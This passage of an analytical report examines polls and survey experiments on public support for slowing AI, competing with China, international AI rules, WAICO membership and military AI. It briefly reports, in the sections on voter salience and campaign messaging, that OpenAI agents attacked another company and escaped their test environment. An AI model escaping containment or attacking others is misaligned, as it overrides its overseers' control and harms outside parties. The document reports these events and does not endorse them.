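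Results also change when a poll lets people avoid the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent thought slowing down AI would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other third weren't sure or didn't answer. In the CBS poll, 55 per cent also wanted to slow down or stop, but 44 per cent chose the current pace or a faster one. A campaigner could report a lead of 42 points from one poll and 11 from the other, even though the same share of people wanted a slowdown. Neither lead would help a politician much in estimating how many voters a slowdown would annoy.

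Public First asked people in the six countries it polled to choose between two statements. One said that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause to reduce the risks. The other favoured continuing to build more powerful models because of their benefits. According to Irtafax, between 45.1 and 50.8 per cent chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6 and 39.8 per cent chose to continue. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that support for the pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. The pause was the more popular choice in all six countries but fell short of a clear majority in most. The pause statement also combined two ideas, so someone who wanted better AI for medicine but also a pause for safety would have struggled to choose.

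### Competing with China

Most Americans in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. They may want both countries to slow down while America stays ahead, in which case they would probably support an agreement. Or they may want companies to be careful and America to lead China, without having considered whether both are possible. CBS News says this wish to compete is part of the reason few people want to stop AI altogether.

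Quinnipiac found the same combination of views. Sada El-Balad reports that 81 per cent of respondents said safety should come before staying ahead, while 69 per cent said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. Those shares add up to 150 per cent, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers, and the apparent contradiction can't be explained by two separate camps.

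When pollsters ask people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. However, respondents give up nothing by choosing safety, and few people would describe themselves as against careful development.

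When people rate competition with China separately, it looks more popular, but how much more depends on how the pollster adds up the answers. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The answers were:

- extremely important: 22 per cent
- very important: 21 per cent
- somewhat important: 34 per cent
- not too important: 13 per cent
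- not at all important: 9 per cent

Some 77 per cent of Americans consider leadership in AI at least somewhat important, but only 43 per cent consider it very or extremely important, so opponents and supporters of a slowdown can each cite an accurate figure. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, compared with eight in ten for human control, according to AP. Most Americans therefore seem to want to compete with China, but fewer of them feel strongly about it than about keeping AI under control.

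Only 12 per cent of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent thought China was more advanced and 33 per cent weren't sure. People who think China is ahead might welcome a deal that restrains it, or they might fear that a pause would make its lead permanent.

Trump's voters are the hardest to win over. In the Public First poll, 44 per cent of Americans who voted for him in 2024 supported a pause and 40 per cent supported continuing. According to Irtafax, nearly half thought the United States should not let other countries overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Dima reports that in several of the six countries, a substantial share would accept their country falling behind if that made AI safer. A treaty would need the votes of some Republican senators, so the views of Republican voters matter more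 than their share of the population suggests.

### Hardly anybody asks about treaties

The published findings from the autumn polls don't appear to include any question about whether the United States should sign an AI treaty, accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories, or pause if China did the same. The closest result from a neutral pollster is Gallup's 2025 finding that majorities of Americans favoured "multilateral cooperation in development" of AI. This could mean agreeing on limits or sharing research so that everyone progresses faster.

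The domestic results may indicate the minimum support for international rules. If 55 per cent of Americans want their own companies to slow down, with no promise that China will do anything, presumably at least as many would support slowing down together, since a joint pause removes the most obvious objection to pausing alone. Americans also don't seem to dislike treaties as such, since majorities supported the Kyoto agreement and the International Criminal Court in 2002.

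But a treaty with China raises problems that a national law doesn't. Supporters would have to trust China to keep its word, or believe that inspectors could catch it cheating. They might also have to let Chinese inspectors see American technology. Neither Kyoto nor the Criminal Court required anything like this. Some people who want Washington to regulate AI would surely object to Beijing having a say. I suspect a joint pause starts out more popular than a unilateral one and loses some of that advantage once people hear about inspections, but no poll here tests this.

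### Polls from advocacy groups

Several of the most quoted poll results come from organisations that want stricter rules. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the March 2023 pause letter, found that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute has encouraged independent researchers to run more such studies.

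In September 2026 the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Respondents had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show which of them people supported.

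Neutral pollsters, like the advocacy groups, find strong support for regulation, and Quinnipiac's figure of 86 per cent is higher than the institute's. They find much less support for stopping development, which 12 per cent chose in the CBS poll and 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's. In the institute's survey, two thirds supported an immediate pause.

The question format probably explains more of this than any dishonesty by campaigners. People who worry about AI will often say yes to a proposal when it is the only one they hear, but most of them choose "slow down" instead if they can. The advocacy group AI Policy Institute found much the same in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), where voters preferred mandatory safety standards to both no regulation and a ban. A campaign for an international pause is therefore likely to lose many supporters once an opponent proposes international testing standards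 instead.

### Steady worry and a growing party gap

Worry about AI was already widespread before the events of summer 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent of American adults held that view in February, almost the same as the 64 per cent AP-NORC found in September. YouGov (2026) put the share of Americans at 71 per cent in early May, and Economist/YouGov found the same share among registered voters in October.

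Some measures had risen earlier. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives reached 55 per cent in March 2026, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September it was 53 per cent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose slightly, from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but this change could easily be due to chance.

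Majority support had existed for months before the US-China agreements of September, and Washington had done little about it, so it is hard to credit public opinion with the agreements. If the public did influence the decision, it was probably because people had started to care more about AI, or because officials had only just noticed what the public thought.

The steady totals also hide a growing division between the parties. In YouGov's survey of 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 82 and 59 per cent in October. The October sample covered only registered voters, and the seven-point fall among Republicans could be partly chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why the gap grew from 5 points to 23. Between the two surveys, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Democrats began to attack him for it,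 so voters may have been following their leaders. Scientists may therefore have less time than they expect to persuade both parties.

Republicans and Democrats still agree on much of the substance. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, and in the Data for Progress poll, 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders bill.

### Did voters care enough?

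In Jain's survey, 27 per cent of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the electorate thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and did.

People's own answers may feel less real to them than a grocery bill, and they may think that voting won't help. Both are good reasons for a politician to give the 27 per cent less weight than the figure suggests.

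AI ranked much higher in a poll that asked about the coming years. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This doesn't contradict Jain's 6 per cent, because the respondents came from many countries and were thinking about the future. But it suggests that politicians planning for later elections should pay more attention to AI than those worried only about the next one.

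Jain's survey ended in early June, before OpenAI's agents attacked another company and before the September warnings. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. The issue may well have mattered more to voters by the November election, but people are much more likely to follow a story than to change their vote over it. Days before the election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Exit polls are better evidence of whether that opposition affected their votes.

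Voters who did care had trouble finding a party to support. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, AP reports. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better on the issue. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump on AI, but that doesn't automatically mean they support a Democratic policy, which most people can't describe.

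AI featured in major races, largely because of data centres, the enormous buildings full of computers that run it. They are noisy and visible from people's homes. In Michigan, according to Common Dreams, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the House partly by appealing to local fears about them. He also called for a pause on AI development. Most candidates could oppose a data centre without saying anything about China or a treaty.

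## What people choose in survey experiments

Ordinary polls rarely ask people whether countries should write the rules for AI separately or together. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment in which 14,239 people had to choose between the two. The survey company Dynata ran it in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 respondents in each.

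### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Here, each respondent saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. The proposals had three features:

- Purpose: strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI.
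- Who develops the rules: government authorities, or technology firms.
- Level: national, or international.

Respondents might have had to choose between a national safety rule from technology firms and an international innovation rule from governments, even if they liked neither. Each person made nine choices about AI, three each for its use in the workplace, policing and warfare.

If a pollster asks whether people support an international treaty on AI safety, a yes might mean that they like treaties or safety. The poll on the Sanders bill similarly couldn't separate support for its pause from support for its ban. In a conjoint experiment, international proposals are as likely as national ones to favour safety. Respondents judged 256,302 proposals, half of them international, so the other features balanced out, and if people chose international proposals more often, it was because those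 proposals were international.

### A large preference and a small one

Respondents preferred safety to innovation by about 12 percentage points. They also preferred international to national rules, but that preference was only about a quarter as large.

| Feature | Share chosen | Alternative | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 56% | Innovation | 44% |
| International rules | 51.5% | National rules | 48.5% |
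| Government authorities | 51.4% | Technology firms | 48.6% |

These shares slightly understate both preferences. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, the two proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show a preference between safety and innovation. When the purposes differed, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61 per cent of the time. When the level of the rules differed, they chose the international proposal about 53 per cent of the time.

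However, these figures are shares of choices, not of people. Suppose 10 out of 100 respondents always picked the international proposal, while the other 90 leaned slightly towards national rules and picked the international one 47.5 per cent of the time. International proposals would win by about 53 to 47, although most people preferred national rules. The average depends on both how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it, so it can't show that a majority wants international rules.

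Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Making a proposal international raised its rating by only 0.06 points, compared with 0.22 for making it about safety. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so people who preferred international rules apparently didn't object much to national ones.

A treaty's purpose therefore seems to affect public support more than the fact that it is a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that people would choose a national safety proposal from a government 56 per cent of the time, but an international innovation proposal from governments 47 per cent of the time. The most popular combination was international safety rules from governments, at 59 per cent.

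The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points, versus about 2 points each for the workplace and policing. This makes sense because a country that limits its own military AI gets little protection if its rivals don't. But people can want international rules for military AI without wanting to ban it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that the public would accept various military uses under certain conditions. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses.

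### The two countries that matter most

The seven countries are split over international rules, which their average does not show. The numbers in the table below are percentage points, and a plus sign means that respondents preferred the option named first.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 | −2.6 |
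| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 | +10.5 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +5.4 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 (not significant) | +2.8 |

Respondents in five countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Any American preference is probably small, because the margin of error runs only from about −1 to +2 points.

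These results complicate the claim that "the public" wants an AI treaty. The United States and China were the two countries where people did not prefer international rules, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without those two countries. The overall average also gives each country about the same weight. Weighting by population would give much more influence to India and China, whose respondents leaned in opposite directions.

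Americans would choose a safety proposal from government authorities about 60 per cent of the time, whether it was national or international. The Chinese figures are 58 per cent for the national version and 54 per cent for the international one. The lack of a preference for international rules therefore doesn't amount to opposition. An American president who signed a safety agreement would probably face little resistance to its being international, but would also get little credit for that.

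Other research suggests that many Americans haven't thought much about who should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the other options, multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular, even though 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 out of 10 or higher. People who cared more about American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", so most people don't seem to see a conflict between the two.

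### Better-placed respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. In the first group, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and the preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

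The "elite" group is better placed than the other respondents, but its members are not decision makers. A well-paid dentist has no more say than a bus driver in whether the country signs a treaty. The comparison is consistent with Kertzer's argument that some of the gap between officials' and the public's views comes from who officials are. It doesn't measure how holding office or hearing from lobbyists affects anyone's views.

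Some of the difference may also come from where these people live. High incomes were much more common in the Indian and Chinese samples (48 and 35 per cent) than in the American, British and German ones (about 13 per cent). Chinese respondents of all kinds had a weak preference for safety and a strong preference for government, and the better-placed group differed from the rest in the same two ways. This comparison was not planned in advance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

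### What respondents did not have to give up

Respondents gave up nothing by choosing an international proposal or, as in the ordinary polls, by choosing safety. The description of an international proposal mentioned rules "agreed internationally by many countries" but not inspectors, lost contracts or a rival that might cheat. The experiment therefore measured whether people like the idea of international rules before anyone has argued against it. None of the nine choices concerned limits on building frontier AI.

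Preferences this small can also depend on how the survey works. Respondents picked the proposal that came first 55.8 per cent of the time, giving it an advantage of almost 12 points over the second, about four times the preference for international rules. This suggests that many people didn't feel strongly about their choices, though it doesn't bias the results, because every feature was equally likely to appear in either position. The preference for international rules was also nearly 3 points stronger in the last group of questions than in the first, so some of it may have developed during the survey.

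Before the experiment, an attention check told respondents to ignore what the question seemed to ask and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 39 per cent failed, including more than half of the Indian respondents. But preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the preferences look weaker in the full sample.

Dynata recruits people online, and people with little education made up only 5 per cent of its Indian sample and 3 per cent of its British one. To compensate, the company gave some of them as much weight as about 17 average respondents. Without weighting, the overall preferences are in the same direction, and the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in China and India. Even with weighting, the survey cannot measure the views of people who never join online panels.

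The Chinese results call for extra caution. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a difference in how people use rating scales. Making people choose between two proposals solves that problem, but respondents who are nervous about criticising the government might well still choose government authorities over technology firms. Nervousness is a weaker explanation for the preference for national rules, because the Chinese government itself calls for international coordination on AI.

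### When AI replaces workers

Details about who gains and who loses can change people's views considerably. Social Europe describes a separate survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and several European states. The survey began in spring 2024, before the 2026 debate about frontier AI, so the answers are not a reaction to the recent warnings.

Respondents considered three situations in which AI replaces workers and said how strictly governments should regulate it in each. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. People may have been more lenient when firms profited because they expected some of the money to reach them, or because they disliked job losses that benefited nobody.

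People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, and ideology was the strongest predictor among the personal characteristics the researchers examined. But the situation mattered at least as much, and people across the political spectrum became more lenient when it included new jobs. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, by contrast, left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. This is probably because questions about workers and profits remind people of familiar arguments between left and right, while questions about national or international rules don't.

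Support for "AI regulation" may therefore fall once people learn which jobs a rule would protect or prevent. Respondents in the eleven countries supported national and international governance about equally, but those who wanted international governance disagreed about whether it should belong to bodies such as the EU and the OECD or to global ones such as the UN.

### What warnings do

Scientists who warn that AI could cause extinction don't seem to be taking attention away from campaigners who work on bias or surveillance, although critics often worry that such warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some saw headlines about catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits.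 Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. Those headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A longer and more personal warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions from the audience. Among 89 people surveyed before and after it, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their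 estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them.

The 89 respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and there was no comparison group. The share who called reducing the risk a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of about three people. The results suggest that warnings mostly persuade people new to the issue, who make up most of the public but probably few of the officials working on AI.

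Being worried is also different from being willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction only 14. The index compares topics, so this doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act on extinction. The exact scores deserve some caution because the post is a second-hand account and argues that campaigners should talk less about extinction.

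Campaigners may not have to choose one topic. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found a message that appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment before discussing future catastrophe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. These tests were focus groups without random assignment, so they can help a campaign write a speech but can't show how many votes it would change.

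### Does mentioning China change the answer?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. To measure the effect of this argument, researchers would need to show it to a random half of their respondents. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, includes an experiment with messages about an arms race. GovAI concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. But the report came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and recent experiments of the same kind seem to be rare.

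Pollsters have asked voters about the trade-off between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if this meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even with China in the question. The poll had no randomly assigned comparison group that was asked without the mention of China, so it can't show how much the mention reduced support. One sentence from a pollster is also much milder than months of advertising.

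### Statements from politicians

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the most informative experiment on whether politicians can change opinions about AI. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation affect the economy, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. A control group read no statement.

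In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these shares by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

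The pessimistic statement made people want more government action but did not make them significantly more willing to act themselves. Across all the groups, about 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did so on the petition website. In the British trial, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition, perhaps because they had spent longer reading about the harms. Far fewer people will probably write to politicians than say in a poll that they would act.

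The effects on opinion did not seem to last either. About two months later, the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no differences between the groups. Donald Trump's election victory and the collapse of the German government between the surveys may have distracted respondents. The smaller sample could easily have missed a remaining effect of 3 or 4 points, but the effect of the pessimistic statement had probably at least weakened.

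The invented politician belonged to no party, so the experiment did not test how party loyalty affects people's response. The statements mostly influenced people who had started with the opposite view, which brought optimists and pessimists closer together. A statement from Trump or a leading Democrat might push them further apart, since each party's supporters would have a reason to accept or reject it before reading the argument. Republicans and Democrats already differ on competition. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. Real party leaders can also repeat their message for months, while respondents in this experiment read the politician's statement once.

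## Differences between countries in optimism about AI and in government positions

The countries with the most worried publics don't seem to be the keenest to join international rules on AI, which is evidence against the idea that worried voters push governments towards such rules. Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most people, but their government resists global regulation. The Chinese are among the most enthusiastic, yet their government has founded a global AI organisation. These two countries could be exceptions, but adding India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil to the comparison doesn't support the idea either.

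### Optimism and worry

Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI in many countries since 2022. In 2025 it interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries and also provided data for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI. Some 59 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024. And 52 per cent said the products made them nervous, so at least 11 per cent held both views.

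China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. People in most North American and European countries were less excited and more nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But Europeans have become more optimistic. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, compared with 9 in China. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year.

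A separate survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. In China and India, over 80 per cent of employees said they used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and 40 to 48 per cent trusted it.

Optimists may still want regulation. In 2025 Ipsos and Google asked people in 19 countries whether advancing science, medicine and other fields or protecting industries through regulation mattered more. India had the largest share choosing regulation, at 54 per cent, even though more than 60 per cent of Indians expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. The Japanese were also confident about jobs, but 67 per cent of them chose science. (Protecting industries is admittedly a different aim from restraining dangerous models.)

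Public demand can't easily explain why the American government resists AI regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of Americans expected federal AI rules not to go far enough, while 27 per cent expected them to go too far. Only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54 per cent, and Singapore's share was 81 per cent.

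### China's organisation

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and urged his audience, which included many delegates from developing countries, to join China in writing inclusive rules.

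For another year, no country formally announced that it would join (TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation is based (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), and a government spokesman said China was the first country to do so.

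Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* has the fullest list of the original members. The website is best known for cars, but the list seems reliable because it contains 10 African and 12 Asian countries, the same numbers that TNW gives. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia and South Africa are on it, and India is not. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the EU signed.

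WAICO seems mainly about spreading AI. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from a Russian business news site, describes its tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and introducing AI into industry and medicine. The founding agreement mentions safety, but none of these tasks involves limiting what a company may build. WAICO therefore counts as a new institution on the outcome ladder, but it gives little evidence of whether its members would accept binding limits on frontier AI.

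China also has its own reasons for wanting such a body. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July, he criticised American restrictions on exporting advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). An organisation that treats access to AI as a matter of fairness strengthens that complaint. At a United Nations dialogue on AI earlier that month, China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs.

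### Eight countries compared

The table compares public attitudes with two international commitments: membership of WAICO and participation in the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The percentages come from the survey by Ipsos and Google, which has no published figure for China.

| Country | Chose science over regulation | General mood | Among WAICO's first 29 members | Council of Europe convention |
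|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No figure | Very optimistic | Yes | Did not negotiate it |
| India | 46% | Optimistic about jobs, increasingly nervous | No | Did not negotiate it |
| Brazil | 62% | Probably optimistic, like Latin America generally | Yes | Did not negotiate it |
| Japan | 67% | Optimistic about jobs | No | Signed |
| Germany | 63% | Fairly pessimistic, less so than in 2022 | No | Through the EU |
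| France | 65% | Fairly pessimistic, less so than in 2022 | No | Through the EU |
| Britain | 54% | Fairly pessimistic, slightly less so than in 2022 | No | Signed |
| United States | 53% | Pessimistic, especially about jobs | No | Signed |

Whether governments with more optimistic publics appear more cooperative depends on which treaty is considered. China and Brazil, where the public is more optimistic, joined WAICO, and the four more pessimistic countries did not. But all four take part in the convention, while China, India and Brazil do not.

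The most likely reason is that both columns mostly show which governments already work together. European governments and their partners drafted the convention, and China recruited WAICO's members largely from developing countries. A government that joins only one may be just as willing to cooperate as others but prefer different partners.

Government positions can also change much faster than public opinion. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under Joe Biden. Five months later, under Donald Trump, it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, as did Britain. The change of president explains the American reversal much better than public opinion does, since Americans had not stopped worrying about AI. Few people vote on AI, so Trump's election is weak evidence that Americans wanted the new policy.

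China's policy doesn't match its public's preferences very well either. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national rules, although their government was promoting a global organisation at the time.

Across a larger group of countries, optimism about AI does seem to be associated with joining WAICO. Stanford HAI singles out China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore for how many people expect AI to change their lives profoundly. Three of these five were among WAICO's first 29 members, compared with only two of the other 26 countries in the Ipsos data, Brazil and South Africa. But the four besides China are all in South-East Asia, where China has been helping governments build up their AI skills, so those governments had a reason to join regardless of public opinion.

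### Other explanations for what governments do

A country's place in the AI industry cannot explain much by itself, because the United States and China both build frontier models and take opposite positions. Control of chips explains more, because the country that controls the best ones has little to gain from rules that would make it share them, while its main rival has a lot to gain. This explanation fits American and Chinese policy but not European policy. La Verità complains that Europe lacks chips, infrastructure and AI models of its own. EU governments could therefore use help with all three, yet none joined WAICO.

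Authoritarian governments such as those of Russia, Belarus and Cuba are well represented in WAICO, but so are democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Regime type probably matters less for whether a country joins than for whether public opinion can influence its policy. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and those leaders have a lot of control over what citizens read about AI. If the government and the public are both enthusiastic, the public may have followed the government. Leaving China out for this reason removes one case that doesn't fit the theory that worry produces cooperation, but the United States doesn't fit it either.

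A country's stage of development explains WAICO membership better than its public's optimism about AI. WAICO offers training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business, and a poor country can use these regardless of how its citizens feel about AI. But India, which is much poorer than Brazil, was not among the first members. It may have been reluctant to join an organisation led by a neighbour with which it competes for influence. Most other developing countries hadn't joined by November either.

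Some governments may mainly want a say in the rules for AI. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because countries that need help with AI usually have little influence over it too. Oman and Brunei, which both joined, are fairly rich and don't have much of an AI industry, so they needed aid less but had no other obvious way to influence the rules. Good relations with China would explain their joining just as well, though, and Singapore, which is rich and much stronger in AI, was not among the first members.

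It is unlikely that governments joined because voters wanted China to lead. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 27 per cent of people trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 53 per cent for the EU. A median can hide large differences between countries, however, and trust in China may be higher in those that joined.

### Military AI in nine countries

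A worried public might not want its government to show restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* provides the best evidence, from a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three involved killing, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

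Respondents in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous weapon lowest of the six, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The study gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. China and Taiwan have very different political systems and are military adversaries, so neither regime type nor loyalty to one side is likely to explain their higher support.

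People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Respondents who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after the researchers accounted for other attitudes, age, gender and education. The difference was 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force and 0.10 for each extra point of perceived risk from AI. The researchers had predicted that worry about AI would reduce support. They suggest that some people who consider AI dangerous may want their own armed forces to have it because an enemy will. People who expect AI to be powerful may also rate both its benefits and its risks highly. It is unclear from the survey which explanation is right, but if the first is, frightening the public could increase support for an arms race as well as for a treaty.

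Moral objections had a narrower effect. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but their average support across all six uses was about the same as other people's. A campaign against autonomous weapons can therefore draw on public unease, but it cannot count on the same people to oppose military AI in general.

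Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. The study's estimates imply that a typical country's average was about 0.3 points from the overall average, while a typical respondent was about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Nationality is therefore a very weak predictor of what a person thinks of military AI. About half of the variation between countries disappeared once the researchers accounted for individual attitudes, such as how useful people thought AI was. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain why one government signs an agreement and another refuses, though countries may differ more in their attitudes to civilian AI.

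### What eight countries can show

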